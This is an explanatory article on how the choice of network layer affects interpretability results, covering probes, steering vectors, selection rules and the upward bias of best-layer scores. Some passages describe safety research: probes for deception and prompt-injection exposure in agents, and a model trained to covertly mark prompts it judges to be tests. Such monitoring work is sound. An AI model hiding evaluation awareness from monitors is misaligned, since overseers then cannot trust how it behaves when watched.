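# Layer choice as a researcher degree of freedom in neural network interpretability

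## Layers, probes and researcher degrees of freedom

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. A language model is a stack of processing layers, numbered from input to output, and most interpretability methods read or change the network's activity at one of them. The researcher usually chooses the layer. Psychologists and statisticians call this kind of choice a *researcher degree of freedom*, meaning an analysis decision that has several defensible options and can affect the result.

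In a typical finding, a team trains a small classifier, or probe, on the internal activity of a 32-layer model and reports that it picks out false statements at layer 20 with a score of 0.94. The team does not report scores for the other 31 layers, so readers cannot tell whether they were close to chance, which would make layer 20 special, or about 0.93, which would make it barely different from the rest. If the test set was small, 0.94 may also just be the highest of 32 noisy scores.

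Real tables can look much like this. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) summarises its probes by "best block", the layer with the highest average score over three training runs. One entry for Mistral-7B, a model with 32 layers, is 0.999 at block 20, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike the imaginary team, the paper also plots scores block by block on one dataset, TruthfulQA.

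### How the layers fit together

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through the layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was already there. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the step as

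h_l = h_(l-1) + block_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, h_0 is the vector for the raw token, and block_l is the computation layer l performs. So h_20 is h_0 plus the updates from the first twenty layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Within a block, an attention component moves information between token positions, and then an MLP transforms each position separately.

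Because layers only add to the vector, it has the same number of entries at every depth. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, that number is 2,304. An analysis written for layer 5 therefore runs at layer 20 with one index changed, and repeating it at many layers (a *layer sweep*) often takes little compute. That is a good reason to run a sweep, but it also makes it very easy to report only the best result. Even though the vectors are the same size, the same fact may be represented quite differently at layer 6 and at layer 20.

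A layer number only partly specifies a location in a network. The full location, or *site*, consists of the layer, the component within it (the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output) and the token position. With 32 layers, three components and two candidate token positions, there are 192 sites. To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide the layer's number by the number of layers, which gives the *relative depth*; layer 20 of 32 is at 0.63. Verbal descriptions of depth are less precise. A caption in the hallucination study places one peak for Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, near block 14, a relative depth of 0.44, but places the peak band for all the study's models in the second half of the network.

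### Tools for reading and changing a layer

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the activations at one site. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher might run 1,000 true and 1,000 false sentences through the model and save the layer-20 vector at each sentence's last token. The probe then learns one weight for each number in the vector, and its score for a sentence is the weighted sum of those numbers.

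The usual measure of a probe is *AUROC*, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie-detecting probe gives three false statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two true statements scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The false statement has the higher score in five of the six possible false-true pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, a *steering vector* changes the model's behaviour. Researchers commonly compute one by taking the difference between two average activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of refusal, where the vector is the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it answers. Adding this vector to the residual stream, multiplied by some strength, pushes the model towards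 refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model away from refusing. The researcher has to choose the layer, the strength and the token position.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a learned dictionary of features for one site. It rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, which might be weekday names, for example. Gemma-2-2B's vector has 2,304 numbers, so an SAE with eight times as many features would have 18,432, with perhaps 50 active on a given token.

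The *logit lens* needs no training. It uses the transformer's output head, which normally turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since residual stream vectors have the same length at every layer, the head can also be applied to the vector from layer 10, for example, to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. Billa ran this on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", where the right next token is "France". Across five families of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24 but was zero from layer 0 to layer 15, so testing only the middle layer would have found no correct predictions.

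### Researcher degrees of freedom

The current concern about choices like these developed in psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and what to control for. To show how easily these decisions can produce false results, they ran a real experiment and found statistically significant evidence for an impossible claim, that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger, by birth date, than listening to a control song did (p = .040).

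Every number in the write-up was true. The short version reported 20 students and a control for their fathers' ages. The full version reported 34 students, a third song that the short version omitted, many other questions, and a check of the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the control for father's age, the p-value was .33.

Simmons and colleagues simulated data with no real effect, where a test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. Choosing among two outcome measures and their average raised that rate to 9.5%, the option to drop one of three conditions raised it to 12.6%, and four such freedoms together raised it to 60.7%. They attributed the problem to ambiguity about the right analysis and the desire for a result, rather than to malice. Their main remedy was for researchers to disclose every variable and condition. For a layer sweep, the equivalent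 would be to report the result at every layer.

A sweep of 32 layers gives a researcher far fewer than 32 independent chances of a false positive. Simmons and colleagues point out that two outcome measures inflate the error rate less when they are strongly correlated, and neighbouring layers share most of their content because each layer's output is the previous layer's output plus an update.

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) addresses the many researchers who say they ran one analysis and never looked for the best result. It distinguishes four procedures, in which y is the data, T is the test and φ is the set of analysis choices. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent of each procedure for layer choice.

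| Procedure | Notation | With layers |
|---|---|---|
| One test, nothing to choose | T(y) | Only one site is possible |
| Choices fixed beforehand | T(y; φ) | The plan names layer 20 before anyone sees the data |
| One test, but the data guide the choice | T(y; φ(y)) | The researcher plots the activations, sees a clean split at layer 20, and trains a single probe there |
| Many tests, best one reported | T(y; φ_best(y)) | The researcher sweeps all layers and prints the maximum |

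Gelman and Loken claim that researchers mostly run a single analysis chosen in light of the data, and that when someone points this out, they hear an accusation of running many analyses and reporting the best one. Choosing a single analysis this way is still a problem because a p-value describes what would happen over many repetitions of the study with fresh data. If other data would have led the researcher to test layer 17, then layer 17 is part of the procedure even though nobody tested it.

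They illustrate this with a made-up study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths test framed around health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men are supposedly more ideological. An effect only among women would also fit, since women might be more sensitive to context. Researchers can be just as flexible in explaining why a result appears at a particular layer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) found that their probes peaked near the middle of the network and noted that this agrees with earlier accounts of factual recall in middle layers. That explanation may well be right, but a late peak would have had an explanation too, and they could not have found an early peak because their sweep started at layer 10.

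Bhandari and colleagues chose their layer carefully. They fixed a *selection rule*, a procedure for using a sweep or a convention to decide which layer to report. They selected the layer with the highest AUROC on a validation set and used it for every test set.

Gelman and Loken admit that criticising people for analyses they did not run is somewhat paradoxical, but answer that anyone who relies on p-values has already accepted this. They have more sympathy for the researcher who says "we found what we found", but that researcher has to give up the p-value. They also concede that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and little measurement error. This matters a lot for interpretability, where test sets can contain thousands of examples and some effects are enormous.

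Researchers have since applied the argument to AI. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choice of model, prompt, decoding settings and metric among the degrees of freedom, and notes that the options multiply. Studies of a model's internals also involve choosing a site, which multiplies the combinations again. One complete set of choices is a *specification*. Multiverse analysis, covered in a later section, runs every defensible specification. Results can vary widely even among competent researchers. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2018 project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for players of colour, to 2.93, meaning nearly three times the odds.

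### Noise and real variation

Layer choice causes two separate problems, and discussions often run them together.

Every layer's score is a noisy estimate, so the highest of many scores tends to be too high. *Selection inflation* is the part of a best-layer score that comes from taking the maximum on the same data used to report it. In a well-known brain imaging study, a similar search across many locations, without correction for the number of tests, found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. In language models the effect can be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and compared the peak accuracy with the accuracy of a layer chosen on separate folds of the data. The gap ranged from 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. A difference of about two percentage points won't make a useless probe look good, but it could easily change which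 of two similar methods scores higher.

Layer choice would also be a problem with infinite data, because layers differ and a result from one may not hold at the next. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured detectors of harmful requests layer by layer. In three model families the scores were nearly flat, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. In a fourth, Qwen2.5, detectors that project activations onto a single direction fell below an AUROC of 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, yet reached 0.975 at layer 22 of the chat-tuned version. Another detector in the same study stayed above 0.95 across the layers where these did poorly.

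Held-out data deals with the noise but not with the Qwen2.5 valley, because a fresh test set would confirm both the low scores and the high one. In that case, the researcher has to report results for more layers or claim less.

### Three kinds of claim about a layer

Whether results from a single layer are enough depends on the claim. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, start from the principle that mechanistic inference depends on measurement, so before interpreting a result, researchers should ask how much of it comes from the way they measured. Their examples include saliency maps, but the choice of layer is also a measurement setting, and it interacts with other settings. When Bhandari and colleagues trained four types of probe for the same property on Llama-3.2-3B, the same selection rule picked a different layer for each type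 (14, 16, 20 and 26).

The weakest claim is that the information is present somewhere. Searching over layers is a suitable way to test it, provided that the researcher accounts for the search. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes a claim of this sort. It reports that probes trained on models with a hidden concept found a linearly readable trace of the concept in the residual stream, even where the model's own output vocabulary did not directly reveal it. A successful probe at one layer is enough to support such a claim, but a failed probe at one layer does not show that the information is absent. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the misuses of probing.

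**"It is present at this depth"** is a claim that compares layers, so the other layers are part of the evidence. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to analyse the trend across layers as well as the peak. The peak may not be unique. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained several architectures on a bracket-matching task, and every one reached a perfect score of 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. The score in such a case is sound, but the choice of "best" layer is arbitrary because it depends on how ties are broken.

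No probe score can establish that a model uses information at a given layer, because a network can carry information that its later layers never use. The researcher has to remove or alter the information at that layer and watch the output. *Refit the Probe* did this at every layer, deleting the direction the probe had found and comparing the damage with that from deleting random directions. The layers where a probe can read information can be far from those where changing it affects the output. On prompts like "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," Billa's nonlinear probe recovered the next day from layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B with 91% accuracy, but steering had no measurable effect at layer 13 and worked at layer 24.

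A failed intervention is also weak evidence, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which later components partly compensated for attention heads that researchers had removed. Even a successful intervention shows only that the site matters, not what it computes.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that some representations span several layers. If they do, a study of one layer captures only part of such a representation, however well the researcher chose the layer.

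## How researchers choose a layer and what they report

Researchers usually choose a layer in one of two ways, according to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026). Some follow a rule of thumb, most often that the middle layers hold the most information. Others train a separate probe at every layer, and sometimes at every token position, and keep the best one. Dimofte and colleagues call the second approach the most common. A rule of thumb takes no extra work, but it doesn't take into account which property the researcher is looking for. Training probes at every layer requires labelled data and a new set of probes for each property.

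Within these two approaches there are at least six selection rules, and each leaves the reader needing different information.

| Selection rule | What it assumes | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer number | The same number suits every model in the study | Where the number came from, and how many layers each model has |
| Fixed relative depth | Models of different sizes do similar work at similar fractions of their depth | The fraction, when the researchers fixed it, and how they number layers |
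| Best cross-validated layer on the training data | The training data can tell good layers from bad ones for the test data | The layers searched, the score, the type of probe and the tie-break |
| Best layer on a calibration set | The calibration set resembles the test set | How the sets were divided, and any other use of the calibration set |
| Best layer on the evaluation data | Taking the maximum barely raises the score | The scores at all layers, and whether later experiments reuse the chosen one |
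| A layer picked after looking at a sweep | The researcher would make the same choice with fresh data | The whole sweep, and the fact that the choice came after it |

### Fixed numbers and fixed depths

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six language models a Norwegian questionnaire that scores five moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty. They then tried to shift the answers with steering vectors, each computed from a single pair of contrasting sentences. They did not search over layers. They added the vectors at layer 15 in every model because two earlier steering papers had steered at mid-depth, where activations are supposed to be fairly abstract, past the surface details of the words but not yet close to the choice of an output token.

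Layer 15 is not at the same relative depth in all six models, however. It is at 0.54 in the smallest Qwen model, which has 28 layers, and at 0.36 in Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42. The mid-depth argument for using layer 15 therefore fits some of the models better than others.

The untested choice of layer matters because the steering mostly failed. In Gemma 4, a vector meant to raise loyalty raised it by 5.7 points on a scale from 6 to 36, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. In two Qwen3 models, the same vector left all five foundations within 0.13 points of one another. The cause could be the layer, the single pair of sentences or the steering strength. Andersen and Dichas had tuned the strength only on NorMistral-7B, a model that failed their check for attentive answers. They list all of these as limitations and confine their conclusion to this setup, and results from a single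 untested layer can't support a much broader one.

Choosing a layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth at least keeps the relative depth constant across models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used a relative depth of about 0.44, which meant layer 14 in two 32-layer models and layer 21 in a 48-layer one. Sadeghi and Becker chose this depth in advance, then checked it with a sweep over ten depths. Averaged over their three concepts, the probe's AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. The sweep also tested their main finding, that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for steering towards it. For truthfulness and sentiment, the predicted pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

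The researchers fixed the depth before running the sweep, so the sweep could only support that choice or count against it. A relative depth of 0.44 may not suit other methods. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applied several interpretability tools to a 16-layer model that its authors had trained to have unusual behaviours. At layer 7, which is also at a relative depth of 0.44, the logit lens beat noise in only one case, although it often did much better in the last layers.

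### Rules that use a sweep

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built probes for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B. For each behaviour, they searched all 32 layers and used the earliest one with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. To cross-validate, they divided the training examples into five parts, trained a probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for scoring. They kept matched pairs of examples in the same part so that no probe was scored on a near-copy of an example it was trained on. They chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They point out that choosing a layer on training data cannot bias the scores on the evaluation sets.

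For deception, the tie-break in favor of the earliest layer decided the result, because layers 12 and 13 both scored exactly 1.000. Every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so the training task was too easy to rank these layers. On two sets of deceptive text from outside the training distribution, the best probe's AUROC was only 0.722, and the cross-validation scores don't show whether another layer, such as 17, would have done better.

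Bajwa and Poesio disclose that they ran the sweep with one kind of probe, based on the difference between the two class averages, and then tested logistic-regression probes at the layer chosen this way. They call this a mild bias towards the first kind. For steering, they instead chose the block of five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect on training transcripts.

With enough data, researchers can set aside a separate portion for choosing the layer. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. They trained on about 55% of the statements, calibrated on 20% and tested on 25%, with no city, drug or other entity appearing in more than one portion. They then chose the layer with the lowest log loss on the calibration portion:

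loss(l) = −(1/n) Σ log p_l(correct label of statement i)

Here n is the number of calibration statements, and p_l is the probability that the probe at layer l gives to the correct label. A statement whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more than uncertain predictions. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so it would not reflect much of this difference. Dies and colleagues needed good probabilities because their measure of belief stability compares probabilities with a threshold, but a different score could have led them to a different layer.

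The study also used its calibration portion to fit the formula that converts raw probe scores into probabilities. This probably makes the log loss at each layer look slightly too low, but it doesn't bias the test results, because neither the fitting nor the layer selection used the test statements. The study repeated the selection for each combination of 12 models, three subject areas and three types of probe, or 108 times in all. Making that many choices by eye would be impractical, and a written rule also lets other researchers repeat them.

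Researchers sometimes choose a layer with the same data they use to compute the published score. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when an AI agent has just read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction. For each of eight models, their main figure shows the layer with the highest AUROC on the strictest held-out set. They describe these layers as "selected descriptively". The scores at these layers range from 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions average between 0.46 and 0.59.

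Taking the maximum cannot account for a gap that wide, so it does not undermine the finding that the signal exists. But the maximum scores are weaker evidence that one model, at 0.979, encodes the signal more clearly than another, at 0.949. The next section covers how large the bias can be. Dong and colleagues publish the scores at every layer and suggest using a small calibration set to choose a layer in deployment. But their later experiments use the peak layers by default, and at least one, which runs one model's probe on transcripts from other models, uses the same held-out attack settings.

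### Choosing after the sweep, and saying so

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested whether a model can tell that someone has tampered with its activations. The model reads nine numbered sentences while a vector is added to its activations on one of them, and it then has to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. In OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers, the researchers tried 25 settings, combining five injection layers (0, 6, 16, 32 and 48) with five strengths.

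The main results use layer 0 and a vector four times as long as a typical activation, and with these settings the finished base model names the right sentence 89.6% of the time. At layer 6, with the same strength, the figure is 37.7%. The model would seem good at noticing interference if a paper reported only the layer 0 result, but rather poor at it if the paper reported only the layer 6 result.

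Rubin and colleagues report both, and they state in a figure caption, the limitations and an appendix that they chose the main setting after examining the sweep. They also explain that they chose it because it gave the finished model its highest accuracy. Knowing this helps readers interpret the graph of performance over training, which uses this one setting from the earliest checkpoints, where the model is at chance, to the end. Part of the rise could come from judging early versions of the model at a setting that suits the final one. For a second experiment, on networks with random weights, they specified the readout layer beforehand.

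*Stories in Space* (2026) steers at layer 9 because a plot of probe accuracy shows that probes for all of its subject areas are approximately optimal there. This criterion is loose enough that another researcher might reasonably choose a neighbouring layer from the same plot. The choice also assumes that a good layer for reading is a good layer for steering. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared the two in speech models and found no selection rule that worked across architectures.

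Dimofte and colleagues propose a way to choose a layer without labels or probes. They list words connected with the property, such as "left" and "up" for direction of movement, and use a method related to the logit lens to estimate how strongly each layer disposes the model to output those words. They then choose the layer with the highest average. For agents moving around a grid, the method selected the best layer in one model and a layer less than two percentage points below the best in another. The word list is a new choice that could affect the result, but deleting a random fifth of it did not change the selected layer in any of five trials. Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that for this property the method did not clearly beat taking the middle layer.

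### Counting the options

Suppose that a researcher wants to build a lie detector for a 32-layer chat model. At each layer the probe can read any of the three components, and it can read the tokens of the system prompt, the user's message or the model's reply. Each of these stretches of text has many tokens, so the researcher also needs a pooling rule to reduce them to one result, such as using only the last token, averaging over all of them, or learning a weight for each. The number of combinations is

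32 layers × 3 components × 3 stretches of text × 3 pooling rules = 864

Two ways of fitting the probe would double this to 1,728. As with layers alone, these chances of a lucky result are far from independent.

Token position may matter more than layer, so a paper that justifies its layer but not its token position may leave the more important choice unexplained. In the grid experiments, Dimofte and colleagues found that accuracy in one model barely changed between layers 11 and 20, but choosing token positions by their method instead of at random raised it by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer.

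A selection rule greatly reduces the number of possible results. Bajwa and Poesio read only the residual stream and fixed one stretch of text for each behaviour in advance. Five probes at 32 layers still gave them 160 possible results per behaviour. Their layer rule reduced these to five, and they reported all five.

Layer choice also matters when a study compares a method with a control. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it classifies a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then checked whether interpretability tools could predict the sign from the model's activations. The study uses three layer rules. One, for linear probes, selects layers using separate held-out labels from the original model. Another, for a lens similar to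 the one in the grid experiments, averages over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from earlier work.

The third tool was an activation oracle, a copy of the original model trained further to answer questions about an activation. Donnelly and colleagues tried it at three depths, with two ways of asking and three ways of scoring, for a total of 18 readouts. They tried each readout at 11 points in the text, giving 198 combinations. The readout they feature, at 75% depth, had the highest median AUROC, 0.632, on the four benchmarks in the results.

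With the extra training switched off, the same readout scored 0.362, so the training appears to add 0.27. But this comparison used the readout that worked best for the oracle. When the researchers used the control's own best readout from the same 18, the control scored 0.580, and the advantage shrank to about 0.05. They report this themselves and conclude that the oracle adds little. Without the second comparison, readers could not have told how much of the gap came from choosing the best readout for the oracle alone.

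### Hidden choices and harmless ones

A sentence such as "we train probes at layer 20" doesn't explain how the researchers chose the layer. They may have left out the other layers' scores, like the imaginary team with the 0.94 probe. If they report those scores but no selection rule, readers can't tell whether the layer came from a convention, a validation set or a look at the test scores. Readers also need to know which layers the researchers tested. Rubin and colleagues list their injection layers, so readers can see that they tested nothing between layer 0, where the model did well, and layer 6, where its accuracy was less than half as high. Accuracy could have dropped gradually between those layers or in a single step.

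Published guidance only partly covers layer choice. Barez and colleagues list six reporting standards for probing studies, including control tasks, trends across layers, and stability across random seeds and data splits. None of the six requires researchers to report how they chose their layer.

Nobody appears to have measured how often interpretability papers omit their rule for selecting a layer. Dimofte and colleagues, who work in the field, describe sweeping as the most common approach, but they don't support this with a count. Papers that state their rules clearly are also the easiest to find and discuss, so they provide little evidence about how many others don't.

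Choosing a layer is often ordinary tuning, no more suspicious than choosing a learning rate. An engineer who wants a deception monitor should look for the layer where it works best. If the search uses one set of data and the published score comes from another, the score is a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure works, including the search. The choice also does little harm when performance varies little across layers, as Sadeghi and Becker showed for their own probes. The search needs more scrutiny if the engineer then claims that deception is located at layer 12, or that the monitor beats a rival monitor whose layer nobody tuned.

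### The same layer in different models

Papers also number layers differently. The formula in the previous section uses h_0 for the vector before the first layer, but Rubin and colleagues use "layer 0" for the first layer's output. Sadeghi and Becker also count from 0, so their layer 14 is the fifteenth layer, and its relative depth is 0.44 or 0.47 depending on the convention. According to a caption in *Stories in Space*, the layer numbers in one of the paper's plots are off by one. An error of one layer hardly matters where neighboring layers give similar results, but it could matter where results change sharply.

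In models of different sizes, the "same" layer could be the one with the same number, the one at the same fraction of the depth, or the one that serves the same function. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, classifies the first two as absolute and relative *positional* correspondence and the third as *functional* correspondence. Components can also correspond because they form at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

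Trott studied where in the network and when in training a very simple mechanism forms, using attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The study covered four sizes of the Pythia model with nine random seeds each, all trained on the same data. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their position varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. If position can shift between copies that differ only in their random seed, assuming that it carries over to a different architecture is risky. However, Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

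The relative depth at which probes peak can also vary within a family of models. In Qwen3.5, the prompt-injection probes of Dong and colleagues peaked at layer 7 of 24 in the 2-billion-parameter version (a relative depth of 0.29), layer 2 of 32 in the 9-billion version (0.06) and layer 18 of 64 in the 27-billion version (0.28). The exact peaks may not mean much, because the signal usually spans several neighbouring layers, but a study that fixed the depth at 0.28 would have probed the 9-billion version about seven layers past its peak.

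One alternative is to keep the selection rule constant and let the layer vary. Dies and colleagues did this for models with 28 to 80 layers, where layer 15 would have been at a relative depth of 0.54 in the model with the fewest layers and 0.19 in the model with the most. "The same layer" then means the layer that does best at the same task under the same rule, and comparisons between studies hold only if the rules match. Bajwa and Poesio found that their high-stakes probe worked best at a relative depth of 0.63 in an 8-billion-parameter model, while an earlier study that drew its training data from the same source had chosen 0.39 in a 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that larger models may compute the stakes earlier. But the earlier study selected its layer by the accuracy of a logistic-regression probe, and they used the AUROC of a difference-of-averages probe, so some of the gap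 may come from the selection rules.

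## Why the best layer's score is biased upward

Selection inflation occurs even if the probes are well trained and the test data are clean. To see why, write the measured score at layer l as

S_l = μ_l + ε_l

Here μ_l is the score that the probe at layer l would get with unlimited test data, and ε_l is the error from using a finite test set, which averages zero. The highest measured score is always at least as high as the measured score of the truly best layer. Since that layer's measured score averages max μ_l,

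E[max S_l] ≥ max μ_l

where E stands for the average over many repetitions with fresh test sets. The two sides are equal only if the truly best layer comes out on top every time.

Suppose that the probes at two layers both perform at chance, and that each measured accuracy is equally likely to be 45% or 55%. If the errors are independent, at least one layer scores 55% in three cases out of four. The better score therefore averages 52.5%, although each probe's expected accuracy is 50%.

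The winning layer's score should drop by at least this much on average in later use, because its true score can't be higher than max μ_l and is lower if another layer is truly the best.

### A worked example with 32 layers

Suppose none of a model's 32 layers contains readable information about some property, so every probe has a true accuracy of 50%. With 100 test items, each measured accuracy has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 0.05. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, the largest of the 32 would average 2.07 standard errors. The expected accuracy at the best layer would be 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.05, or about 60%.

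The researcher might also test each layer for significance at the 5% level. If no layer has a real effect, each test has a 95% chance of being non-significant, so the chance that all 32 are non-significant is 0.95^32, or 19%. The chance of at least one false positive is 81%.

A larger test set reduces the bias but not the chance of a false positive. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the expected best accuracy falls to about 51%. The chance of a false positive stays at 81% because the accuracy needed for significance falls along with the standard error. Adding more options raises the expected best accuracy only slowly. Even if all 864 combinations for the lie detector in the previous section were independent, the expected best accuracy with 100 items would rise only from 60% to 66%.

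The example assumes that all layers are equally good, which is when selection inflation is largest. If one layer had a true accuracy of 90% and the others 50%, it would almost always be selected, and its score would have almost no bias. Inflation also shrinks as true accuracy approaches 100%, because the standard error shrinks. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 98%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

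### Neighbouring layers share their errors

In a real network, errors at different layers are correlated because neighbouring layers share most of their content and researchers score every probe on the same test items. If the probe at layer 15 gets a sentence wrong, the probe at layer 16 often will too. Shared errors move many scores up or down together, so the gap between the best layer's score and the rest is smaller. The table below repeats the example with the same correlation between every pair of layers.

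| Correlation between errors | Expected accuracy at the best layer | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |

No single row describes a real model, because neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured the false positive rate directly, though in a model that predicts protein structures, not a language model. They trained probes at each of its 48 blocks to find the parts of a protein that line its binding pockets, then repeated the work 100 times with shuffled labels, so that there was nothing to find. When one layer above the 5% threshold counted as a finding, roughly seven in ten shuffled runs produced one. With 48 independent layers, the figure would have been 91%. Correlation between the blocks lowered it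 to about what 23 independent layers would give.

Correlation also makes false positives appear in several neighbouring layers at once, so agreement between those layers can look convincing but is not independent confirmation. To find where a signal first appears, a researcher might look for the first group of consecutive layers that pass a threshold. In the protein model, a rule requiring three consecutive layers still gave false positives in 12% to 17% of the shuffled runs. Requiring five reduced this to between 4% and 7%, close to the intended 5%. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring stages, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues inserted a weak signal at stage 20, and the three-layer rule placed its start at stage 1.

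The bias is larger when the researcher doesn't know in advance whether a higher score should indicate the positive or the negative class. An AUROC of 0.3 is then as useful as one of 0.7, so the researcher picks the layer with the largest folded score, 0.5 + |AUROC − 0.5|, and chance errors in either direction can raise a layer's score. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.058. Over 32 independent, uninformative layers, the expected best score is about 0.62 without folding and 0.64 with it. The chance that at least one layer passes a one-sided 5% threshold rises from 81% to 97%. Correlation between layers reduces the bias less when scores are folded, because even a single uninformative layer has an expected folded score of about 0.55. Some evaluation-awareness scores, covered in the next section, also take a maximum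 over layers.

### How large the bias is in practice

The most direct measurement comes from models of brain signals. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied six models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a probe at each internal stage of each model and compared two ways of choosing the stage. M_s^val and M_s^test are the scores of stage s on the validation and test data, and ŝ is the stage with the highest validation score. The *selection penalty* is

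π = max_s M_s^test − M_ŝ^test

For example, if the best test score at any stage is 0.90 and the stage chosen on validation data has a test score of 0.85, the penalty is 0.05.

Jeon and colleagues calculated the penalty on three benchmarks for trained and random-weight versions of six models. Across these 36 combinations, the penalty averaged 0.034, and the largest was 0.191.

Penalties of this size changed conclusions. Researchers often use layer sweeps to argue that an intermediate layer holds more information than the output layer. In 9 of the 36 cells, the intermediate stage chosen on test data beat the output, but the one chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below the output. For the LuMamba model on an Alzheimer's disease benchmark, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. A real intermediate peak remained in 11 cells. The largest, a lead of 0.202, was in the researchers'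 own model. That model had a lead of 0.183 even with random weights, so the peak came mostly from its architecture rather than training.

The overall average hides a big difference between the benchmarks. Averaging the twelve published penalties for each one gives:

| Benchmark | Test windows (five seconds each) | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|
| APAVA, Alzheimer's disease | 159 | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a, imagined movement | 1,152 | 0.016 |
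| Lee2019, imagined movement | 2,600 | 0.011 |

The 159 windows in APAVA come from only four people, and recordings of one person resemble each other, so the test set has far fewer than 159 independent observations. Scores from such data can be noisy. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffled participants' diagnoses and found that its probes' AUROCs had standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.11. Test-set size can't be the whole explanation, because BCI IV 2a has just two test subjects and didn't show a large penalty. However, its scores were close to chance at nearly every stage, which left little room for one.

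The penalty π includes both the inflation of the best test score and any loss that arises when validation data favour a stage that really is worse for the people in the test set. The average of 0.034 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the inflation in these models.

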